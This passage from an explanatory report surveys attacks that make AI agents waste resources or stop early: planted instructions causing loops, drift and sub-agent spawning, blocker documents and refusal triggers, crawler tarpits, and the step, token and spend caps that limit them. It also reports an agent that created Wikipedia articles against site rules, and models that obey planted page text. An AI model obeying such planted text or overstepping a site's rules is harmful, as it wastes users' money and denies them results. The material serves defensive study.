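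The attack was much weaker when the instruction came from outside the user's request. An email agent got stuck in 90% of cases when the instruction was in the request, but in only 20% when it was in an email the agent read. For an agent that analysed spreadsheets, the rate fell from 85% to zero. A bare command to repeat something seems unrelated to the task, so the agent can easily ignore it. The later attacks give the agent a reason to continue, which may be why they work better through retrieved text, even on newer models.

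An agent can also drift through actions that are all different but add nothing useful. Suppose the review site claims that a sound comparison needs independent confirmation of every figure. The agent looks up a dishwasher's noise level, then the laboratory that measured it, then the laboratory's accreditation, and so on for 60 pages. If each page adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads 6.5 million extra tokens, and the run uses about 12 times as many tokens as it should. The search for a table of distances between Asian capitals was a small example of drift.

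Drift is harder to recognise than repetition, because no request occurs twice and a careful researcher might have made any one of them. An operator would have to judge whether the latest page brought the agent any closer to an answer. (A later section covers software that tries to detect such loops.)

Some agents can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task, and a page could exploit this too. Suppose the page claims that each of five product groups needs its own investigation. The agent starts five sub-agents, which all read the same page and start five more each, making 30 in total. If each sub-agent takes 20 steps and reads 580,000 tokens, together they read 17.4 million, and the whole task uses 31 times as many tokens as it should. The sub-agents can work at the same time, so the bill rises quickly, even though no agent takes more than the usual 20 steps. Another round would add 125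 sub-agents and 72.5 million tokens.

There is less evidence for spawning than for repetition or drift. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that Google DeepMind researchers list "sub-agent spawning traps" among the ways to attack agents. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes one way such an attack could spread, in which text planted in one agent's memory also affects agents that inherit that memory. Neither source reports how many extra agents a web page can make a real product start.

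Zhang and colleagues measured whether a loop can spread between agents that already exist. When they controlled a spreadsheet agent that passed its results to an email agent, the email agent got stuck in 80% of cases. Between two email agents, the rate was 30%. But the attacker in these tests had direct control of the first agent, which a web page wouldn't have. To start new agents, the page would also need to reach an agent with permission to start them. The chain in the example would end after the first five agents unless they had the same permission.

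## Can a page simply make an agent give up?

A page can also deny a user the result by getting the agent to stop too soon, for example by claiming that the task is already complete or that automated visitors may not continue. Suppose the agent comparing dishwashers opens the review site at step 5 of a 20-step task and gives up. At the illustrative prices used earlier, with caching, the run costs about 11 cents instead of 45, an amplification factor of 0.24, but the user doesn't get the table. If three retries fail the same way, the four runs together cost almost as much as one complete run.

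### Browser agents that stop or loop

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on agents that operate a web browser. They built a travel website called City-Explorer, posted hostile comments on it as text or images, and gave the agents harmless tasks such as summarising the page. Of the four agents, Do Browser runs as an extension in the user's own browser, Browser Use opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, and OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator run on remote machines.

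The comments were disguised as notices that would help with the task, rather than as orders to ignore the agents' instructions. A comment meant to end a task early, for instance, could report an error and warn that the site's information was no longer reliable. To cause a loop, the team used an image telling OpenOperator to keep refreshing the page until more content appeared. The agent did this for several minutes and then crashed, so the user got no summary.

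The team also ran Browser Use with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 20 times for each combination of attack and model. The denial-of-service attacks succeeded in 90–100% of trials. The paper doesn't separate early stopping from looping in this figure, and its detailed demonstrations include a loop but no early stop. It also gives no step counts, so we can't calculate an amplification factor to compare with those for termination poisoning.

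Newer models have replaced both of these. With only 20 trials, a measured rate of 90% is also compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The tasks made the attack easier, because an agent summarising one page is certain to read the comments on it and has no reason to look elsewhere, whereas an agent comparing dishwashers could try another site.

### Documents that block an answer

Researchers had already made models refuse to answer in simpler systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These systems search a collection for passages that resemble the user's question and give the closest matches to a model. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added one "blocker document" to the collection to stop the model from answering a particular question. The document began with the question itself, which put it among the five retrieved passages more than 97%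 of the time. The rest of the text was meant to make the model refuse, for example by saying that it lacked information.

The team wrote this second part in several ways, the simplest being a plain instruction. Another was an automated search that swapped tokens at random and kept changes that brought the system's reply closer to a refusal. On the small model Llama-2-7B, the plain instruction blocked 55–90% of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the collection and the retrieval method. Text produced by the search blocked 58–65%, so an attacker facing an undefended model would often have gained nothing from the extra effort.

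Documents optimised on one model seldom worked on another. Those made for small open models blocked at most 19% of questions on other small models and at most 13% on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents optimised directly against commercial models blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash and one of ten on GPT-4o. These tests are too small to show whether larger models are harder or easier to block.

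The attacker also had to know the exact question. In tests on the small models, rewording the question reduced the success rate to 16% or less. Someone who publishes a web page rarely knows how an agent will phrase its search, and the agent can search again if the first results don't help.

### False alarms

An attacker can also exploit the fact that models are trained to refuse dangerous requests. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted an obviously harmful request in the retrieved text and presented it as the user's real question. The model refused, and the user's harmless question went unanswered. The attacker knew the questions in advance but needed no access to the model.

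On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, this attack blocked 79% of answers from GPT-4 and 91% from Gemini. On two other sets, it blocked about 25% from GPT-4 and about 50% from Gemini. HotpotQA may have been an easy target. The system failed to answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions even without an attack, so the retrieved passages may often have contained little the model could use. The team left those unanswered questions out of the results.

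Many applications also use a guardrail, a separate model or filter that checks text for danger. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short strings that make a guardrail reject harmless requests. Using the weights of Meta's Llama Guard 3, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of such requests. Without access to the weights, their best strings made GPT-4o refuse less than 16% of the time. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

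In this study, the attacker tampered with the template that the user's software wraps around every request, which a web page can't do. The template usually kept the string in a fixed place. When the position varied, the success rate on Llama Guard 3 fell from 99% to 84% in otherwise similar tests. Longer requests were also harder to block. An attacker who puts the string on a web page can't fix its position this way, so it would probably work less often there.

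Filters that look for prompt injection can raise false alarms too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) measures how much more often these filters flag harmless text when it contains words typical of attacks. If a harness drops every page that its filter flags, someone could hide an honest review page from agents by posting a comment that contains such words.

A guardrail can also fail because it takes too long. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that imitates the format of a guardrail's own analysis, which makes the guardrail reason at length. In tests of guardrails alone, this text increased token use by a factor of 13 to 63, and in complete systems it increased the delay by a factor of up to 148. If the check times out, the harness can let the agent continue unchecked, which is unsafe, or stop it, which gives the attacker a denial of service.

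### What newer models do

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected planted instructions from real websites. Some tell AI readers to end with an error or claim that they have no permission to use the page. The team asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats and checked whether they obeyed the planted text instead. Small models obeyed in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models in 0.6%. These rates cover every kind of instruction in the sample, not just those that tell a model to stop.

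Wording probably explains much of the gap between 0.6% and the 90% in *Mind the Web*. Nearly all the instructions from real websites were blunt orders to drop the current task, while Shapira and colleagues wrote theirs to look like useful advice. A website owner could do the same, so the low rates don't show that newer models would resist a better-written page.

When the models received the server's complete response, including all the page's code, the size of the page caused far more failures than the planted text. The input was too long for some models, so 25.8% of runs ended in an error, while the models obeyed the planted instruction in only 0.2% of runs.

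Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, studied whether page text can stop agents that someone is using to do harm. Their benchmark places a text in the second page an agent opens and records whether the agent halts. It covers recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The success rate depended heavily on the model, and all four kinds of text also stopped agents with harmless tasks. A manually written stop command halted harmless agents as readily as malicious ones. Such text is therefore a poor safeguard against misuse, but it can still stop some agents running on recent models. The benchmark ensures that the agent sees the text, so the success rate on the open web would be lower.

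### A published off switch

For a time, a page could stop Claude by including a test string that triggered a refusal, without needing to persuade it of anything. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers this string so they could check how their software handled refusals. The string was public, and some people copied it into web pages.

In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a personal blog, hoping to reduce spam written by language models. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside an HTML `<code>` element. The block took time to take effect because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of requesting the current one. Once it took effect, a user who asked Claude about the blog saw a notice that safety filters had paused the chat.

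The operator of an unattended agent had less warning. In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor put the string on the talk page of TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that had been creating articles against the site's rules. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post by the agent, reports that the scheduled runs stopped without an error message whenever they fetched the page. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the operator first removed its Wikipedia task. This didn't help, probably because the string was still in the context from earlier runs. The problem took twelve hours to find. The operator then cleared the context and added code to replace the string before the model could read it.

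*TomWikiAssist*, an independent account in The Wikipedian, confirms that the string silenced the agent the first time but not the second, after a change to the code. The twelve-hour figure comes only from the agent's post.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that if an application stored the conversation and sent it to Claude again at each turn, a single copy of the string made every later call fail until someone removed it. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this by May 2026.

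### How stopping differs from prolonging

An early stop is easy to miss because it uses so little computing. Olejnik warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that a forced stop can look like a normal completion unless the software treats it as an error. Users may see a refusal without suspecting an attack, because models also refuse harmless requests by mistake. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't answer a question about where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, even with no blocker document, because the question set off a filter for sexual content.

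A single early stop is usually easy to recover from once someone notices it. The user has lost little time or money and can start again without the hostile site. Some products now recover automatically. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an announcement from Anthropic that requests flagged by certain safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. A false alarm would then give the user an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer.

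However, automatic retries need a limit. If the harness restarts the agent whenever it gives up, and the agent opens the same page each time, the early stop becomes an endless loop. The NVIDIA customer-service assistant in the previous section had this flaw because it retried empty answers without limit.

More people can benefit from stopping an agent than from wasting its time. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. A site owner who wants fewer automated visitors also has a reason to prefer stopping an agent early, because one caught in a loop may keep requesting pages. Frichette points out that a customer of a shared system could use forced refusals to escape automated compliance checks.

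A competitor might hope that refusals will drive away an AI service's customers. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from chat logs by comparing cases where the same model refused and answered nearly identical requests. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other models showed no clear effect. These were chatbot conversations, and people may react differently when an agent fails at a longer task.

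Output caps, step budgets and spend caps don't help against early stopping, because the agent uses fewer resources than usual. Shapira and colleagues list eleven possible defences against their attacks and consider only three relevant to early stopping: detecting planted instructions, training the model to resist them, and asking several models to agree on each action. They list limits on the number or rate of actions as a defence against loops but not against early stops.

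### When a limit finishes the attack

Limiting the length of a run protects the operator's budget, but it can leave the user with the same result as if the agent had given up early. Suppose the dishwasher task needs 20 steps, including the final answer, and the harness allows 25. If the review site causes six needless steps, the harness ends the run before the agent can write its table. With caching, that run costs about 60 cents, while giving up at step 5 would have cost 11 cents. In both cases the user gets nothing, unless the harness saves partial results or makes the agent write an answer before the budget runs out.

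More generally, if a task needs *n* steps and the budget is *B*, an attacker has to add only

*B* − *n* + 1

steps to prevent the answer. A tight budget therefore limits the bill but makes denial of service easier. If the operator raises the budget to 100 steps, the page has to cause 81 needless steps, but a failed run can then cost $4.58.

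## Does this happen on the real web?

Some websites contain text or pages meant to waste an AI visitor's resources. Surveys have found them in small numbers, and most seem to come from site owners who want to keep automated visitors away. The surveys count these attempts but don't measure any resulting losses.

### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of two to three billion web pages a month. The team first searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were in harmless text, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. The team therefore used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding text, and people checked the results.

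Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to add context to AI summaries, promote a business or keep AI readers away. A smaller number were attempts to steal data or delete files.

To keep AI readers away, one site tried to lure them to a separate page that never stops sending text. Google suggests the aim was to waste resources or cause timeouts. As with any oversized download, the harm would depend on whether the harness limits how much it reads. Google doesn't report how many such pages it found or whether any agent opened one.

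Google also repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This doesn't show that denial of service is increasing, because the figure covers malicious injections in general. It may not even include the endless page, since Google's headings use "malicious" only for data theft and destruction. Google doesn't publish the numbers behind the percentage, so the increase could amount to very few pages.

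The security company Forcepoint published a similar investigation in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

### How rare planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues, who ran the tests of 13 models described in the previous section, also measured how common planted instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 typical phrases and reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (websites or separately named parts of them) in the sample. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two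 services that index internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387 instructions.

The team inferred each instruction's aim from its wording. Some instructions had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
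| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Disruption is the largest group, but most of it has little to do with running up costs. In 8,469 cases the text contains instructions to output some kind of garbage, and the most common template in the whole collection is a request for random numbers. A model that followed these instructions would spoil its summary but might use fewer tokens than usual.

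Only one of the ten most common templates is a request for endless output, in this case a fixed text repeated indefinitely. It appears 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. These counts may overstate how widespread it is, since at least 733 of the hosts must come from Censys and Shodan. The Common Crawl sample has only 285 hosts with any instruction. The team also found 1,022 instructions on 1,017 hosts in a response header named X-LLM. A response header is technical information that a server sends before the page itself. These are probably the same instructions, because the counts are so close. If so, few agents would see them, because a harness that passes on only the text of a page leaves the headers out.

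In the Common Crawl sample, 80.6% of the instructions came from the site's own operator, 17.6% were in material that others had supplied, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. A stranger sabotaging someone else's review page, which would be hard for the site's owner to prevent, belongs to this last and rarest group.

### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models and found that they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text. The rate was 8% for the three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, LFM-2 2.6B and the smallest Qwen3.5). It was 2.4–3.4% for the other groups, which were five medium-sized models (Mistral Small, Step-3.5-Flash and three larger versions of Qwen3.5), three large open ones (Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b) and two closed ones (GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini).

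The overall rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of it, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. According to the team, code and structure show a model that a passage is hidden from human readers, whereas in plain text it looks like any other paragraph. The input-length errors described earlier also account for part of the drop.

These rates don't measure how often a page wastes an agent's resources. Each model wrote only one summary, so it couldn't get stuck in a loop, and the team recorded whether it obeyed the planted text but not how many tokens it used. The closed models pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of runs, but in six cases across the study a model pointed it out and obeyed it anyway.

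Obeying a request for a very long output wouldn't necessarily cost much. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a personal website with a hidden request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. At the price and speed assumed earlier, and with one token per word, the full reply would cost $75 and take over 17 hours, but an output cap of 16,384 tokens would stop it at about 25 cents. Unit 42 rates this kind of attack as low severity.

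Unit 42 gives its highest rating to a page that tries to make an agent run a fork bomb, a command that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer runs out of capacity. This could crash the machine, but only if the agent can run commands on it. Unit 42 writes that attackers have "actively weaponized" planted instructions, but its evidence is the text on the pages, not damage to anyone who visited them.

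### Tarpits for crawlers

Tarpits use up a visitor's resources without giving it any instructions. People build them mainly against crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models.

In January 2025, a programmer who goes by Aaron B released a tarpit called Nepenthes. As 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains, a simple crawler downloads a page and then the pages it links to. Nepenthes answers every request with a page of random links that lead back into Nepenthes, so the crawler always has more to fetch. The pages are deliberately slow to load. According to OSnews, each address always produces the same page, which makes the pages look like ordinary files, and the owner can add computer-generated babble to try to spoil the crawler's training data.

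Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested a similar tarpit, Iocaine, with their own crawler. For comparison, they built a normal site with the same page size and number of links per page. The crawler finished the normal site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it stopped at the team's limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still on its list. Each request removed one address from the list and added an average of 4.37 new ones, so the list kept growing and only a limit in the crawler could end the visit.

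Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, offers a milder version. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a maze of AI-written pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare puts invisible links to the maze on the site's normal pages, but only for visitors it suspects of unauthorised scraping. The links also help it identify bots, on the theory that no person would go four links deep into such material. Cloudflare uses what it learns to protect its other customers, so the maze can be useful even if a crawler leaves quickly.

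### What tarpits cost and whether they work

A tarpit also uses its host's resources, because the host has to serve all those pages. Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) notes that Nepenthes' delays keep it from using much processor time. But OSnews warns that crawlers will request so many of the endless pages that they keep the processor busy. It adds that Nepenthes can't distinguish AI crawlers from search engines, so a site that uses it may disappear from search results. Cloudflare avoids most of these problems by writing the pages in advance, storing them itself and telling search engines not to list them. Even customers on its free plan can turn the maze on.

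*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) provides the best evidence of how crawlers behave on an endless site. Dan Silvers built a website for a fictitious company with tens of billions of possible pages, and didn't slow or block any visitors. It received a billion requests in five months, including 248 million from Alibaba's crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. So large AI companies' crawlers will request an enormous number of worthless pages from a single site. But the host had to handle up to 1,500 requests per second, and Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. Silvers relied on donated computing power and bandwidth, which most site owners don't have.

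None of this shows that the crawlers' owners were harmed much. A crawler can download and store a page without running a language model on it, so each request takes far less computation than an agent's step. Aaron B says that crawlers have requested Nepenthes pages millions of times, while someone claiming to run an AI company said online that such a maze is easy to avoid. Zhang and colleagues found 511 captures from the Nepenthes maze in six monthly Common Crawl archives, an average of about 85 per archive, so Common Crawl did enter the maze but can't have wasted many resources there.

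It is also unclear how many site owners use tarpits. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that the number using Nepenthes is hard to determine, partly because owners have a reason not to announce the trap. In the Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, only 64 of the 3,312 posts about actions against AI concerned tarpits.

### Can a trap for crawlers catch a user's agent?

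A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation states that bots which respect no-crawl instructions will ignore the maze. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that the crawlers of major AI companies generally follow robots.txt, but agents that browse the web often don't. A trap meant to catch only badly behaved crawlers could therefore catch an agent working for an ordinary user.

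Once inside, however, an agent has less reason to stay than a crawler, because it normally chooses links that seem useful for its task instead of following nearly every one. If the agent comparing dishwashers reached a page of scientific facts or random babble, it would probably go back and try another site. It might still lose time on a page that loads slowly. Iocaine could also block its work completely, because it sits in front of a site and can return a nonsense page instead of the one the agent requested. The user would then not get the review, but the agent would probably not waste many tokens.

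Silvers's figures hint that few agents end up on such sites. He lists 9,274 requests from "ChatGPT" separately from GPTBot's 151 million. If the "ChatGPT" requests were made on behalf of users, as seems likely, the crawler made about 16,000 requests for each of them. The figures don't show whether any agent stayed for more than a page or two, and an agent that controls an ordinary browser might not be listed as "ChatGPT".

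### Holding hostile agents on purpose

Defenders have had more success with traps built around what an agent is looking for. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence against AI agents that break into computers. Mantis sets up fake services with obvious weaknesses, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. When an agent exploits one, Mantis adds instructions to the server's reply. These can lead the agent into a loop of pointless actions that makes it process as much text as possible in each round, or trick it into giving the defender access to the attacker's machine.

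Mantis was over 95% effective in tests with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test counted as a success only if Mantis stopped the break-in and also achieved its own aim of stalling or counterattacking. The figure is a success rate, not an amplification factor, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

*WebMaze* (2026) describes a newer defence that fills a website with decoy pages to distract AI-driven scanners searching for security flaws. The researchers tested it on DVWA, a practice website with deliberate flaws, using three scanners running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three reached every page with a flaw when the defence was absent, but they reached none when it was present and spent most of their visit on decoys. On a second practice site, Mutillidae, their coverage had ranged from 12% to 47% and fell to under 5% with the defence.

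Agents can therefore get lost in a maze if its pages resemble what they are looking for. A shopping agent might be harder to trap than a scanner, because it can leave as soon as it has a price, while a scanner has to explore the whole site. Mantis also has a safeguard that ordinary tarpits lack. It plants its instructions only after a visitor has exploited a weakness, so an agent that comes to read a review would never trigger it.

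### The owner's case and the user's case

Site owners who set traps reasonably complain that they pay for the bandwidth crawlers use and may get no readers in return. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in one day. Robots.txt is only a request, and some crawlers disguise themselves. In Silvers's logs, Alibaba's crawler presented itself as a Chrome browser arriving from a Google search. Such crawlers are hard to block because they can switch to new network addresses. Cloudflare argues that a block also alerts the crawler's operator, who then changes tactics.

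The user's complaint is reasonable too. An agent reading one review for a user puts about as much load on the site as a person reading it would. If the agent falls into a trap, its user or operator pays for the wasted tokens, while the company whose crawler annoyed the site owner loses nothing. The user also doesn't find out what went wrong, since a trap works best when the visitor doesn't recognise it.

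A clear refusal would be better than a trap for both the site owner and the user of an agent, because the agent would leave after one request and could tell the user why. But a refusal does less to stop a disguised crawler, and the site owner often can't tell a crawler from a user's agent. Traps that activate only after suspicious behaviour, such as hundreds of requests in a minute, would affect fewer users than traps that activate on the first visit.

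### Why a real attack would be hard to find

The surveys by Google, Khodayari and colleagues, and Unit 42 don't identify any victim whose agent wasted a measured amount of money or time on a hostile page. The large bills described earlier came from accidents, stolen keys or deliberate heavy use. The lack of identified victims is weak evidence that attacks aren't happening, because the surveys would miss many of them.

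Google and Khodayari's team both searched for phrases typical of planted instructions. A page can waste an agent's effort without such phrases, by claiming that a dishwasher comparison is only half finished, presenting a decoy problem or being enormous. The methods that worked best in the laboratory are therefore among the hardest to find this way. The surveys also make the attacks look cruder than they are. For example, many of the search phrases Khodayari and colleagues used describe the blunt orders that make up most of their collection.

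A hostile site can also show its planted text only to agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a normal page. The archive leaves out most social media too. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in ordinary page elements were gone, so an operator who investigates a strange bill a few months later may find nothing wrong with the page.

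Most operators would have no reason to investigate, because an extra dollar or two looks like normal variation between runs. Even if an operator traces the cost to one page, the intent may be unclear. An endless series of pages could be an attack, a tarpit for crawlers or an online calendar that lets visitors click forward forever.

To show that a page caused a loss, an operator would need a copy of the page exactly as the agent received it, along with the agent's log and token counts. They would then have to repeat the task several times with the page and several times without it, which could easily cost more than the original loss.

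## What do output caps, step budgets and spend caps stop?

An operator can limit the damage from a hostile page without detecting it, by setting fixed caps on tokens, steps, time or money. A cap ends a model call or a whole run when it is reached, whatever caused the usage. But each kind of cap covers only some of the ways to waste an agent's resources, and some widely used agent kits don't cap steps or spending unless the developer sets a cap.

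### Limits on a single call

The harness, or the tool that fetches pages for it, limits how much text one page can add to the context. This page-size limit doesn't stop a long series of small pages or a short decoy problem, and the agent may not tell the user when a page has been cut short.

The harness sends an output cap, in tokens, with each request, and the provider's software stops the model when it reaches the cap. At the illustrative price and speed used earlier, a cap of 8,000 tokens limits one reply to 12 cents and 100 seconds. But the cap applies to each call separately, and it doesn't limit what the model reads.

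An output cap cuts off a reply that reaches it, perhaps in the middle of an action that the harness then can't run. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents), lists the output limit among the reasons a model may have stopped, so a harness can tell a truncated reply from a finished one. If the harness just retries, the operator may pay for the same long reply again.

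Reasoning tokens usually count toward the output cap, so a decoy problem can use up the tokens needed for the answer. In the FreshQA test described earlier, OpenAI's o1 averaged 7,150 reasoning tokens with a decoy. In an average run, a cap of 8,000 would have allowed all of that and left 850 tokens for the answer. A cap of 4,000 would have roughly halved the waste, but the user would often have got no answer.

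Many reasoning models also have an effort setting. Anthropic's kit offers five levels, from "low" to "max", and uses the model's own default if the developer doesn't choose one. According to the documentation, lower levels use fewer tokens, but it gives no maximum for any level. Lowering the effort therefore reduces the tokens spent on decoys (by about half in the tests on o1) without capping them. It also weakens answers to hard questions. A developer can limit this effect by lowering the effort only for sub-agents that do simple work, such as fetching and reading pages.

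### Limits on a whole run

A step budget is the most direct protection against termination poisoning, because the harness ends the run even if the model has not marked the task as finished. It also stops an agent that repeats itself or drifts off task.

A step budget doesn't limit how much happens within a step. According to Browser Use, the agent in version 1.0 of its software writes and runs Python code at every step, and such code could open many pages. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an Anthropic guide to spending limits, includes the log of a research agent in which a single script started ten web searches.

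The count can also reset. In Anthropic's kit, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its limit begins a new turn with the count back at zero. OpenAI treats one run of its agent loop as one turn of the conversation, so the user's next message starts another run. Users usually want this, but a program that automatically tells the agent to continue would make the limit ineffective.

A developer can also limit calls to a particular tool. Anthropic's kit lets the developer's code inspect each call before it runs and reject it, for example to block page requests after the tenth. Claude then receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. This limits the number of pages, but each rejected call still uses a step, and the agent may switch to a different tool. OWASP recommends limiting both queued actions and total actions.

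Timeouts protect against slow pages and long reasoning, but a harness that times each operation separately may not limit the total time. Cloudflare, which hosts browsers for agents, has separate timers for loading a page, waiting for part of it to appear and performing an action, and the agent gets an error if any of them runs out. In July 2026, before version 1.0, Browser Use allowed 120 seconds per step by default, so a hundred steps could have taken three hours and twenty minutes. Version 1.0 allows 1,700 seconds, or about 28 minutes, for the whole run.

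A time limit only loosely limits spending. At 80 tokens per second, a model can write 136,000 tokens in 1,700 seconds, which would cost about $2. But an agent that starts ten others could spend ten times as much in the same time.

### What the defaults are

Developers often keep a kit's default settings, so the table shows what happens if they set nothing. It also shows what the software returns when a run reaches a limit.

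| Software | Documentation | Default limit on a run | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Agent SDK | September 2026 | None on turns or money | An error with no final text, but the developer can resume the session |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | July 2026 | None on money | A pause, with files and conversation intact |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | Late 2025 | 10 turns | An error |
| LangGraph | November 2026 | 25 super-steps | An error |
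| Browser Use 1.0 | 2026 | 100 steps and 1,700 seconds | One last turn to hand over partial work |
| Docker Agent | Undated | None on money, tokens or time | A message naming the limit |

The OpenAI figure comes from Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's documentation, and OpenAI may have changed the figure since. Docker's *Budget* describes the software company's agent program, in which every limit is optional.

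The step limits aren't comparable because each tool counts steps differently. Anthropic's kit counts only turns in which Claude uses a tool, while Browser Use counts every request to the model. LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, counts super-steps, which are rounds in which it runs every part of the program that is ready. In a simple agent, a model call takes one round and the resulting tool call takes another, so 25 super-steps allow about twelve tool calls. Parts that run in parallel share a round, so the count doesn't limit how many can run at once.

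The dishwasher comparison from earlier sections normally takes 20 steps, so it would fail under the OpenAI and LangGraph defaults even without an attack. A developer would have to raise the limit for the task to finish. Browser Use would let it finish but would also allow 80 wasted steps. In Anthropic's kit, the run would continue until the model ended it.

A very low limit isn't always possible either. LangChain's Python reference page *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a component that rejects any limit below 25 super-steps because a lower one would break valid runs.

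An instruction telling the agent to stop after ten pages can't replace a limit in the software. When the context gets long, Anthropic's kit summarises older material, and according to its documentation the summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. Even if the instruction survives, text on a hostile page may lead the model to disregard it.

### How the limits combine

Suppose a harness sets an output cap of 8,000 tokens and a step budget of 50, and the model's context window holds 200,000 tokens. The most that one run can write is

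50 × 8,000 = 400,000 tokens,

and the most it can read is

50 × 200,000 = 10 million tokens.

At the illustrative prices, that is $6 of output and, without caching, $30 of input. Halving the output cap would lower this $36 ceiling by $3, while halving the step budget would lower it by $18. With almost all of the input cached, input would cost about $3, and the output cap would matter more.

An agent rarely comes near its output cap. One that writes 500 tokens per step produces 25,000 tokens in 50 steps, so termination poisoning can use up the whole step budget without triggering the cap. If there is no step budget, the output cap doesn't limit the total bill, because the agent can always make another call.

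A page-size limit slows the growth of the context. If the harness passes on up to 25,000 tokens of each page, eight pages fill the context window, and the model can read close to 10 million tokens over 50 steps. If the harness passes on only 1,500 tokens of each page, the context starts at 10,000 tokens and the model writes 500 per step, the total is 2.95 million. But Anthropic puts an average web page at 2,500 tokens, so the 1,500-token limit would cut off 40% of it.

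Sub-agents multiply these totals if each one gets its own allowance. The 31 agents in the earlier spawning example could together write 12.4 million tokens and read 310 million, at a cost of up to $1,116, without any agent exceeding its limits.

### Waste spread over many calls

*Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, is the clearest test of what a per-call output cap doesn't stop. The team changed only the text that ordinary tools give the model, such as input descriptions and progress and error messages, and used an automated search to refine the wording. An altered tool still returned the correct result, but only after the agent had called it several times and written a long list of filler in each call. If the model shortened the list, the tool prompted it to write the list again.

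They tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, on 464 requests from two sets of tool-use tasks. Output was capped at 16,384 tokens per call, so an attack confined to one call could not exceed that. A version of OverThink, the decoy attack described earlier, averaged at most 13,053 tokens. The altered tools made the models write far more over several calls, averaging 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per request depending on the model and task set. Eleven of the twelve averages were above 60,000.

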